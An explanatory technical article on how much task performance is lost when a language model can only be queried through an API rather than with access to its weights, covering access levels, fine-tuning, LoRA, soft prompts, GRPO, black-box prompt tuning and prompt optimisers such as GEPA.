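# How much task performance is lost when a language model can only be queried through an API

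## What an API shows, what it hides, and how the loss is defined

A language model's access gap on a task is the best score someone could reach with full control of the model's internals, minus the best score someone could reach by only sending it text and reading its replies. The gap matters because the companies behind many of the strongest models keep them on their own servers. Outsiders use such a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests and receive answers. They cannot copy the model, retrain it or inspect its workings.

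A business choosing between a closed model and a downloadable one wants to know how much performance it would lose to the closed model's restrictions. Testers looking for dangerous abilities have a harder question to answer, which is whether a model that fails their test through an API would also fail for someone with better access, such as the developer's own staff or a thief who had copied the model.

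### From text to output

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. A small program splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token. The model's layers successively mix these vectors with one another and multiply them by the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The intermediate results are called activations.

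The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function known as softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. The logarithm of p(i) is the token's log-probability. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

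Suppose there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top token's probability falls to 51% at temperature 2 and rises to 87% at temperature 0.5. Another common setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens before sampling. If the second token is the right answer, the text returned at temperature 1 will be wrong about three times in four. An estimate of that token's 24% probability from the text of 100 responses still has a standard error of about four percentage points. If the API also returns log-probabilities for the most likely tokens, a single request gives the figure.

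Weights and gradients come in during training. Developers show the model an example and compute its error, usually the negative log-probability of the correct next token. The gradient is the direction and rate at which that error changes as each weight changes. Training moves every weight a small step against its gradient,

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ is the set of weights, L the error and η the step size, and repeats this over a great many examples. Fine-tuning is the same process, continued on examples of a particular task. Developers can also compute a gradient with respect to the input embeddings, which shows how to change the prompt's vectors so that the error falls. Both calculations run backwards through every layer, so both need the weights and the activations. One such pass yields a suggested change for each of billions of weights. Someone who sees only text learns much less from an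 attempt, namely how good that answer was.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three kinds and also proposes access levels for outside evaluators. A firm that wants a model to sort customer complaints into ten categories can illustrate the three kinds.

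- **Black-box access** means sending inputs and reading outputs, and nothing more. The firm can reword its instruction, paste in some complaints that staff have already sorted, ask several times and take the majority answer.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal quantities, such as log-probabilities, or the ability to submit input embeddings in place of words. The firm might find that the model keeps giving "delivery" 45% and "billing" 40% on complaints that are really about billing, and correct for that lean.
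- **White-box access** covers the weights, activations and gradients, including the ability to fine-tune. The firm can train the model on its whole archive of sorted complaints.

Prompt optimization methods divide in the same way. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods that use gradients to choose prompt words or train prompt vectors directly have limited use on closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. Methods that propose a new wording, call the API and keep whatever scores better can run on any model.

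Some arrangements don't fit neatly into this scheme. In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains the hidden weights on them without showing the customer any gradients. Charnock and colleagues class this as grey-box access, and call fine-tuning white-box only when the evaluator also specifies the error to minimise. Their black-box category includes several things that paying customers don't normally get, such as the model's raw reasoning text and "helpful-only" versions that have had no harmlessness training. An evaluator with black-box access in their sense may therefore have much more access than a member of the public with an API key.

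### What the APIs return in late 2026

Providers used to return more than they do now. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports that most commercial providers return a log-probability only for the token actually produced at each step, and no longer let customers raise or lower individual logits. It suggests that providers may have been reacting to attacks that used those features to recover details of hidden models.

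At OpenAI, one of the largest providers, access to log-probabilities depends on the model. The response format in OpenAI's *Create a model response* still has fields for the log-probabilities of each output token and its most likely alternatives. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 as its most capable model, returns no log-probabilities and accepts no custom temperature or top-p, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

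Current models reason in ordinary tokens before giving the visible answer, and access to log-probabilities depends on whether this reasoning is switched on. In *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, OpenAI tells customers to remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot. OpenAI notes in its current guide to reasoning models that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject requests to switch it off, so the same rule would leave them without log-probabilities too. Outsiders who want log-probabilities from this family therefore have to run a model without reasoning, which on hard problems is probably weaker than the system people use.

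Even if a reasoning model returned log-probabilities, they would be less informative than they look, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning that came before it. To estimate the model's overall chance of answering correctly, a tester would have to average over many runs of reasoning, which again takes many requests.

OpenAI's API does not return the text of a model's reasoning, although OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens and reports how many each request used. In some configurations, customers receive the reasoning tokens in encrypted form and can send them back so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning in a later turn. For models of the GPT-5.5 generation, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes summaries that customers could request in place of the raw text. Customers can also control the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra has five effort levels, from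 "low" to "max", and a separate "pro" mode that uses more computation per request at a higher cost.

API users also can't always tell which version of a model is answering. OpenAI offers snapshots, named versions that are meant to keep behaviour consistent. Older ones carry a date, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the only name in the snapshot list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is the undated gpt-6-astra. Another name, chat-latest, deliberately follows whatever model ChatGPT is using and moved to a new version in both August and October. Behaviour can also change while the name stays the same. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images, kept the names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Such changes add noise to any comparison made across dates. Results also can't be replicated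 through the API once a model is retired. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and the dated GPT-5 snapshot is due to be retired on 11 December 2026.

Fine-tuning services once gave outsiders a partial way around not having a model's weights. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve service in stages, as set out in its *Deprecations*. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to start. Since 2 July, the service has also been closed to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to create new training jobs, but their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying versions. GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning.

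A public API also puts other software between the customer and the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards on a released product can obscure the model's capabilities, and that request limits can leave a tester with too few results to draw a statistically sound conclusion. OpenAI runs automated checks for misaligned behaviour during GPT-6 Astra's agent work, and these can stop a conversation for review. A low score through such a service might be due to the model, the checks, or both.

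### Capability, measured performance and elicitation

A test score depends on both the model and the procedure used to test it. The same model might get 60% of a set of problems right from a bare question and 75% when the prompt includes solved examples and the settings allow long reasoning. Both figures are measured performance. The model's capability is what it could do under the best possible procedure, which no test measures directly. Barring luck and leaked answers, a success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because another procedure might work.

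Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform a task as well as it can. It includes rewriting prompts, supplying tools, sampling many answers and, for those with the weights, fine-tuning. Evaluators must judge how far to go, because they can't try everything. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible 20-token instructions. Nearly all are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many to test. Charnock and colleagues argue that, in black-box testing generally, sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of inputs, so the result depends on which elicitation techniques the evaluator uses.

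### The access gap, and why it cannot be negative

Write S(m) for the average score that a model reaches under method m, taken over the randomness in the method and in the model's sampling. The access gap is then

G = max S(m) over white-box methods − max S(m) over black-box methods

with model, task, data and effort the same on both sides. The same model means the same weights in the same version. The same task means the same questions and the same marking. The same data means that both sides may draw on the same examples, even if they can use them to different degrees: an archive of complaints may be too long for any prompt, yet fine-tuning can take in all of it, and that difference is a real part of what access buys. Giving one side 5,000 examples and the other side five would measure the value of data instead. Effort covers computing and human labour.

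G cannot be negative. Anyone who has the weights can also write prompts, sample answers repeatedly and attach tools, so the white-box methods include every black-box method. The best performance among white-box methods is therefore at least as high as the best among black-box methods.

Even if effort is fixed, so that hours spent on fine-tuning are lost to prompt writing, the loss cannot be negative as long as the white-box side can do everything the black-box side can. The maximum covers every way of spending the budget, including spending all of it on prompts. The condition fails if the holder of the weights must rent hardware out of the same budget while the API customer pays a subsidised price, or if the provider's service includes a search tool that the weights alone lack. A negative figure is then possible, but it reflects the difference in prices or tools rather than the effect of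 access to the model.

Experiments nonetheless do not measure G itself. They compare the best methods that somebody found, with a finite number of runs. Let w be the number of points by which the white-box search fell short of its true best, and b the same shortfall on the black-box side. Then

measured gap = G + b − w + noise

G, b and w cannot be negative, so a negative measured gap means that the white-box side was searched less well or that the difference is noise. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 71% and the best prompt for the untouched model scores 74%, a measured gap of −3 points. The person who did the fine-tuning could use the untouched model with that prompt instead, so if 74% is an accurate average, the white-box maximum is at least 74%. The experiment compared only one training recipe with one prompt, so it doesn't show that owning the model lowers performance.

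If a researcher instead optimizes the fine-tuning carefully and writes the prompt in five minutes, b is large and the measured gap overstates the performance lost by using an API. A positive measured gap is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on G unless we know how thoroughly the researcher optimized both the fine-tuning and the prompt.

G also combines two effects that a tester may want to separate. Training on thousands of sorted complaints can bring out a skill the model already had, or it can teach the model the firm's own categories, which it had no way of knowing. (Examples in a prompt can teach too, on a smaller scale.) The business benefits from both effects, but someone asking what a model can already do would want to count only the skill it had before training.

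### Why the measurement needs an open model

Both halves of G have to be measured on the same model, and outsiders can measure only the black-box half on a closed model. Its developer has the weights and could measure both. Everyone else has to use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers measure the black-box half using only the open model's text inputs and outputs, then use its weights to measure the other half.

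The result was measured on the open model, and applying it to a hidden one assumes that the two respond alike both to better prompts and to training. They may not, because the hidden model may be much larger, its developers may have trained it differently, and they may already have built in much of what outside fine-tuning would add. Zhou and colleagues found that automated prompt search helped less as models grew, but this covers only the black-box half of G. If fine-tuning also helps larger models less, the gap could widen, narrow or stay the same. The study also left out reasoning models, and GPT-6 Astra cannot be run without reasoning. An estimate for such a model would be more believable if it came from open models that also reason before they answer, and if it held steady across several sizes and developers.

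## Adapting a model with gradients or with prompt vectors

An access gap can only come from the extra methods that a model's weights make possible, and most of these are forms of training. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and reinforcement learning change the weights or add to them. Soft-prompt tuning keeps the weights fixed and trains a few vectors placed before the input. All four normally depend on gradients, though in 2022 researchers showed how to tune prompt vectors without them, using an API that gives users more access than usual.

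### Full fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning, the firm that wants to sort complaints continues training the model on its own archive and can update every weight. Each example pairs a complaint with its correct category, and the error is calculated only on the category's tokens.

A text prompt adds to a model's input but leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can alter which tokens the model connects, which facts it recalls and how likely it is to give one kind of answer rather than another.

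Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight in the model, requires access to the weights and gradients. It also takes a lot of memory, because Adam, a common update rule, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, this way takes 1.2 terabytes of memory. Each new task also produces a separate 350-gigabyte copy of the model.

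### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, cuts this cost by restricting how the weights can change. A model's layers consist largely of matrices that multiply vectors. Call one of them W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, so that an input x now gives

h = Wx + BAx

apart from a constant that scales the second term. A reads r numbers off the input, and B turns each of those numbers into a direction to add to the output. The rank r is therefore the number of independent ways in which training can change what the matrix does.

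Each attention matrix in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or 150,994,944 weights. With r = 4, B and A have 49,152 numbers each, or 98,304 in total, which is one for every 1,536 weights in the original matrix.

Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the original model. If both matrices started at zero, their gradients would stay at zero and neither would change. After training, the user can add BA to W and store the result as a single matrix, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. *BaLoRA* (2026) still describes the standard method this way.

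For GPT-3, LoRA reduced training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With a rank of r = 4 and only two of the four attention matrices in each layer adapted, the file for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 with LoRA, which trained 0.8 million parameters, and 88.9 in earlier published results with full fine-tuning of all 355 million. A task that requires broader changes to the model may need a higher rank, and as r rises towards the full size of the matrices, LoRA approaches full fine-tuning.

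None of this reduces the access that training requires, because training must still hold the original weights in memory and backpropagate through them to compute the gradients for B and A.

### Soft prompts

A text prompt can only use vectors from the model's embedding table, but a soft prompt can use any vectors. The trainer places, say, 50 vectors before every input and uses gradients to adjust their numbers to reduce the error, while the model's weights stay fixed. In RoBERTa-large each embedding has 1,024 numbers, so a 50-vector prompt has 51,200 trainable numbers.

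In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang added trained vectors to the attention step of every layer, where each token gathers information from others. Attention compares a token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of other tokens, then mixes those tokens' "value" vectors in proportion to how well their keys match the query. Prefix tuning adds trained keys and values in each layer, while ordinary prompt tuning adds vectors only at the input and lets the model compute the keys and values from them (*An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, 2023).

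*Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reports that Li and Liang found training a prefix directly to be unstable, so they trained a small network to produce the prefix and discarded the network afterwards. Hu and colleagues found that adding more trainable parameters to a prefix did not steadily improve results. They also suspected that prefixes do worse partly because they take up space the model could have used for the task.

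Training a soft prompt usually requires gradients, but a customer needs only an API that accepts embeddings to use one. With this grey-box access, the customer could submit a prompt that the provider had trained.

In a small experiment in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found that trained vectors could adapt a network better than tokens could. They trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a coin with a different bias, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the networks learned to estimate a coin's bias from the flips so far. The researchers then tried to adapt a network to a coin with a bias of 0.2 by putting six tokens in front of the sequence. The only tokens were heads and tails, so they tested all 64 possible prefixes. None gave the best possible predictions, but six trained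 vectors did.

No six flips can lead an ideal predictor trained on such coins to a 20% chance of heads, because after h heads in n flips it puts the chance of another head at (h + 1)/(n + 2). One head in six flips gives 25%, and no heads gives 12.5%. Three heads in 18 flips would give 20%, but the predictor would still be unsure, and its estimate would shift with every new flip. The trained vectors evidently put the network in a state that corresponds to much stronger evidence than six real flips could supply. Genewein and colleagues expect soft prompts to beat text prompts on frontier models too, given enough data to tune them, but they are extrapolating from networks with a single hidden layer.

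### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

Fine-tuning on examples needs correct answers for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own attempts. One widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It repeats four steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts, or rollouts, at the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
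2. A program or another model gives each attempt i a reward r_i. In mathematics this can be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
3. The trainer computes each attempt's advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation), using the group's own mean and standard deviation.
4. The trainer changes the weights to make the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

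If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

The fourth step maximises the average, over all tokens and attempts, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where ρ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function holds ρ within a band around 1, so the trainer gains nothing by pushing a helpful token's probability far beyond that band in one update. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, a term that *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves out. PPO, an older method, trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory but, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*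 (2025) notes, often means drawing far more samples per question.

An API customer can carry out the first three steps. The fourth requires the probability of every token under the current weights, and the gradient of that probability. Without them, the customer can use the scores to pick the best answer or revise the prompt, but the model itself will not improve.

GRPO can learn only from differences within a group. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, a problem that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls critical on hard questions. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, a group of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of including at least one success. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 tries, the chance is about 6%. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO mostly makes the model more reliable at what it could already do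 occasionally, although skills can build on one another over long training.

The gains can be very large. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) recounts that DeepSeek created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO to the base version of its V3 model, with rewards only for correct answers and for following a set format. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

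That 55-point rise does not measure the access gap, because 15.6% was the score before training, not the best score prompting could have achieved. DeepSeek's ordinary V3 chat model scored 39.2% on the same test in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Outsiders would probably gain less from further training today's reasoning models, which have already had much of this training.

### The limits of prompts and prefixes

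Text prompts, soft prompts and prefixes all work by giving the model additional things to attend to. Suppose that, in one layer, a token divides its attention among three words of the input in the proportions 60%, 30% and 10%. A prefix then takes half of all the attention. The three words now get 30%, 15% and 5%, so the first still gets twice as much as the second. If the prefix takes a share s,

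new output = (1 − s) × old output + s × (what the prefix contributes)

A prefix can scale down an attention layer's original output and add a vector to it, but it cannot make a token attend more to the third word than to the first. LoRA or full fine-tuning can, by changing the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) bases its theory on this restriction. The paper shows that soft prompts and prefixes are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, even with the same number of trainable values, and cannot teach a model tasks that need new attention patterns. In its experiments, as Genewein and colleagues summarise them, prefixes brought out skills the model already had but could not add new ones.

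The formula describes one layer with its inputs held fixed. In a deep model, the prefix's effect on one layer changes the queries and keys in the next, so attention in later layers can shift. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes did alter attention patterns substantially but prefix tuning still performed badly, which suggests that something else causes the poor performance. It also notes that the prefix's share of attention shrinks as the input grows. A short prefix may therefore have little effect on a long document.

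Genewein and colleagues found a different limit when they changed the target so that each sequence came from one of two equally likely coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. The best predictor starts at 50% and moves quickly towards 20% or 80% as the flips come in. But a network trained on all possible biases treats any prefix as evidence about a single coin, which concentrates its estimate around one value and can't produce two separate peaks. Soft prompts of 6 or 25 vectors improved the predictions but didn't reach the optimum. LoRA and full fine-tuning of the Transformer both reached it.

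In their theory, a long enough text prompt is sufficient if the target is a single task that the training data covered. It may fail if the target mixes several tasks or requires substantially new behaviour. Nobody can list all the tasks that a large language model's training covered. Such a model can also be prompted with the sentence "the coin is one of these two", whereas the coin-flip network has tokens only for heads and tails. The two-coin result therefore shows that prompts can perform worse than weight changes, but not how often they do on ordinary work.

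The number of possible text prompts also limits what they can make a model do. A list of 1,000 yes-or-no questions has 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible answer keys, but there are only 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens. A model that always picks its most likely token gives one answer key per prompt, so prompts of this length can produce only a tiny fraction of the answer keys. More generally, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, for some sets of questions, no model with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers through text prompts whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers.

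They also proved that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A model that fails a task without a prompt will probably still fail with a prompt much shorter than the task. If the prompt is much longer than the task, the model tends to give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token.

These are worst-case results. A firm's complaint categories, unlike a random answer key, follow rules that a model has already largely learned. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) designed a transformer that, given the right soft prompt, can closely approximate any function in a very broad class. In effect, the weights already contain the functions and the prompt selects one. They also constructed, for a given one-layer transformer, simple datasets that it could not memorise with a prompt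 of any length. A prompt can do a great deal if the model already contains what the task needs, but theory does not establish how far any particular commercial model does.

### Black-Box Tuning

By 2022 some of the largest language models were available only as paid services, and customers could not train soft prompts for them because the services returned no gradients. In *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) proposed finding the vectors by trial and error. They tested the idea on RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in blanks in text. To classify a film review, for instance, they added "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's logits for "great" and "bad".

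The difficulty is the number of dimensions. A prompt of 50 vectors with 1,024 numbers each has D = 51,200 numbers. With gradients, one backward pass shows how to change all of them. Without gradients, nudging each number separately to see its effect would take 51,200 calls to the model for a single step. Sun and colleagues therefore searched a much smaller space. They wrote the prompt as

p = Az + p₀

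where p₀ is a starting prompt made from the embeddings of 50 randomly chosen tokens, A is a random matrix with 51,200 rows and 500 columns, and z is a list of 500 numbers. A and p₀ stay fixed, and the search changes only z.

To choose z they used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over possible solutions and moves it towards the better ones. Each round goes as follows:

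1. CMA-ES draws 20 candidates for z from its current distribution.
2. The user's computer turns each candidate into a full prompt, Az + p₀.
3. The user sends each prompt to the service together with the whole set of training examples, and receives the logits for the possible answers.
4. The user computes the average error of each candidate from those logits. CMA-ES then moves the centre of its distribution towards the candidates with low error, and stretches the distribution along directions that have worked.

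The budget was 8,000 calls, enough for 400 rounds. Each call processed the whole training set, usually 16 examples per category. A task with two categories therefore had 32 examples per call, and an API that handles one example per request would have needed 256,000 requests to do the same work.

A random 500-dimensional slice of a 51,200-dimensional space contains a good prompt because good prompts form a large region, and a random slice will usually meet a large enough set of solutions. If there were only one good prompt, the slice would almost certainly miss it. Similarly, a line drawn at random in a room will almost never pass through a chosen point, but nearly every line crosses the plane of a given wall if extended far enough.

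A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of dimensions that still gives satisfactory results. Sun and colleagues relied on earlier work by Aghajanyan and colleagues, which found that adjusting only a few hundred numbers, projected at random onto all of RoBERTa's weights, could recover 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. After pre-training, a model appears to need only a small adjustment to gain many useful skills. LoRA's use of small matrices is based on a similar idea.

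Sun and colleagues found that searching a 100-dimensional subspace often missed good solutions, while searching a 1,000-dimensional one could fit the training examples without generalizing to new ones. With 16 examples per category, they reported that their method scored higher on average than gradient-trained prompts or full fine-tuning.

### The access that Black-Box Tuning needs

The method is "black-box" in the sense used in optimization, because it uses a function's values but not its gradients. The name is misleading as a description of access to a language model, because the method submits embeddings and reads logits, which are both forms of grey-box access. The user also needs to know some of the model's embeddings to build p₀. For tasks that compare two sentences, Sun and colleagues started from a prompt they had trained with gradients on a public dataset.

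Sun and colleagues got significantly worse results when their search used accuracy instead of an error computed from the logits. With 32 training examples, accuracy can only move in steps of about three percentage points, so small improvements to a prompt often lower the error without changing accuracy.

As of late 2026, no major commercial API appears to offer what the method needs. The public interfaces to OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's main models accept text, images and other files, but not vectors to use in place of tokens. (Some providers sell "embedding" services, but these turn a customer's text into vectors for uses such as search, and don't feed a customer's vectors into a language model.) Providers also now return too few log-probabilities for the method. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who work on prompt vectors themselves, say in *Collaborative Discrete-Continuous Black-Box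 Prompt Learning for Language Models* that searching over words is better suited to services such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### BBTv2 and later work

Sun and colleagues revised the method in *BBTv2* (2022) after finding several weaknesses. The original did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another, unless it started from the gradient-trained prompt. On a topic-sorting task with 14 categories, it had not converged after 8,000 calls. With some models other than RoBERTa, it reached 100% accuracy on the training examples but barely improved on new ones.

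BBTv2 puts trained vectors in every layer, as prefix tuning does. For RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers, that is 24 × 50 × 1,024 = 1,228,800 numbers, which the method sets by searching over 24 × 500 = 12,000. A single large search did not work, so BBTv2 runs a separate CMA-ES search for each layer. It cycles through the layers from bottom to top, running one round on each. The same 8,000 calls allow about 17 rounds per layer. The justification is that each layer adds its result to a running total, so the search can treat the layers as roughly separate problems. BBTv2 also matches the spread of the random matrix to that of the model's own vectors, and no longer uses a gradient-trained starting point. Its average score was about level with that of full fine-tuning, again with 16 examples per category.

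This made the method stronger but even less practical for outsiders. A service would have to let users insert vectors into every layer, and users would need to know how widely the model's internal activations vary.

Later researchers had trouble getting the original method to work on newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that it scored below a hand-written prompt on all five of their datasets with Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model from 2024. Their own method alternates between choosing the words of the starting prompt and adjusting z. It adjusts z by comparing the error at z + μu and z − μu, where u is a random direction and μ is a small step, and then moving z toward the point with the lower error.

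In *CBP-Tuning*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2025) also saw accuracy fall on most of their reasoning tasks when they applied the original method directly to LLaMA-2-7B. In their remedy, the provider uses gradients to train a small "prompt generator" for a field such as medicine and shares it with customers. Each customer then searches for 500 numbers that adapt the generator to a particular task. This could work if providers wanted to offer it, but it requires more from them than running an ordinary API.

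Another group of methods moved the vectors to a model that the customer controls. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes one of these, InstructZero, which feeds a soft prompt to an open model to generate an instruction in plain words. InstructZero then runs the instruction on the hidden model and uses the resulting score to choose the next soft prompt through Bayesian optimization, a search method. The hidden model receives only text, so this is black-box access in the strict sense.

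The open model often writes the same instruction for many different soft prompts, which wastes queries. *PRESTO* (Chu, Lee and Kim, 2025) assigns each instruction's score to every soft prompt that produced it, which gives the equivalent of 14 times as much scored data for the same number of queries.

The term "black-box tuning" has also changed meaning. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) applies it to methods that train a small open model to correct a hidden one, though these methods still use the hidden model's logits. *ExecTune* (2026) describes how people adapt API models with trained "guide" models that steer the hidden model, and with programs such as GEPA that use a language model's feedback to rewrite prompts in ordinary text.

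## Searching for better text prompts

A customer who can't train a model can still change its prompt. The firm that sorts complaints can add instructions and worked examples, either writing them by hand or having a program search for better ones. Both methods need only black-box access, so the black-box side of the access gap depends largely on how well the search works.

### Instructions and worked examples

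An instruction can state a rule that a model would otherwise need many training examples to learn. For example, "If we charged the customer twice for a late parcel, choose billing" covers a whole class of complaints. But someone at the firm has to know the rule and think to write it down, and experienced staff often can't explain how they decide.

Worked examples get around this problem. The firm pastes in some complaints with the categories that staff chose, then adds the new complaint, and the model continues the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning.

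A model may learn less from a few examples in its prompt than it appears to. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which examples with wrong or random answers often worked about as well as correct ones. The model presumably learned the format and the possible answers from those examples and relied on what it already knew for the rest. The order of the examples can matter too. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which reordering the same examples changed accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

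Hundreds of examples give a model much stronger evidence about the task. The ideal coin-flip predictor described earlier estimates a 20% chance of heads after either 3 heads in 18 flips or 59 heads in 298. One more head raises the estimate to 23.8% in the first case but only to 20.3% in the second. A language model is not an ideal predictor, but the same logic suggests that very long lists of examples help most when the right answers follow the firm's own conventions, which a few examples would leave uncertain.

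The firm pays for those examples on every request, though providers often charge less for repeated text. Five hundred complaints of 150 tokens each add 75,000 tokens to the prompt. An archive of 100,000 such complaints would take 15 million tokens, far more than most models accept. A model fine-tuned on the archive needs none of it in the prompt.

### From APE to TextGrad

A prompt optimiser automates the trial and error of prompt writing. APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), from 2022, gives a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and has it generate instructions that might produce those outputs. APE then scores each instruction on other examples and keeps the best.

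Later methods generate new candidate prompts differently. OPRO (2023) shows the prompt-writing model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. EvoPrompt (2023) maintains a population of prompts, has a model combine pairs and alter the results, and keeps the highest-scoring prompts.

MIPROv2 (2024) searches over instructions and worked examples together. As Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, it drafts a range of instructions and collects examples that the model has already solved. It then uses Bayesian optimization to predict, from the combinations tried so far, which untried ones are likely to score well.

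All these methods learn from scores. TextGrad (2024) also has a language model read what went wrong, in a procedure modelled on gradient descent. Melcer and colleagues break this kind of method into three requests to a language model:

1. How should this answer change to get a better evaluation?
2. How should the prompt change so that the model gives an answer like that?
3. Rewrite the prompt accordingly.

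The replies to the first two requests are the "textual gradients". They are written advice, and no one computes a derivative.

### One iteration of GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written feedback with an evolving population of prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems that may call a model several times, with a separate prompt for each call. The user supplies starting prompts, a scoring function, some examples and a limit on rollouts. GEPA splits the examples into a feedback set, which it learns from, and a validation set, which it uses to compare prompts. After scoring the starting prompt on the validation set, it repeats these steps:

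1. It chooses a parent. For each validation example, GEPA finds the prompts with the highest score so far. It removes any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then draws a parent at random from the rest, favouring prompts that lead on more examples.
2. It runs the parent on a minibatch, a few examples from the feedback set, and records the model's reasoning, tool calls and answers. The scoring function returns a number and, where possible, an explanation, such as a compiler's error message or a list of requirements that the answer failed.
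3. A language model reads the current prompt, the transcripts, the scores and the feedback, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt. In a system with several prompts, GEPA rewrites one per iteration, taking them in turn.
4. It runs the new prompt on the same minibatch and discards it unless the average score has risen.
5. If the score has risen, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set. Those scores count when it next chooses a parent.

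When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

Suppose the validation set has three questions. Prompt A gets only question 1 right, prompt B gets questions 2 and 3, and prompt C gets only question 3. GEPA discards C because B solves the same question and one more. A has the best score on one question and B on two, so GEPA picks A to work on a third of the time and B two thirds of the time. An optimiser that always worked on the highest scorer would never return to A and would lose whatever A does that solves question 1. In a test on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.4 points with GEPA's rule and 6.1 points when they always chose the best prompt.

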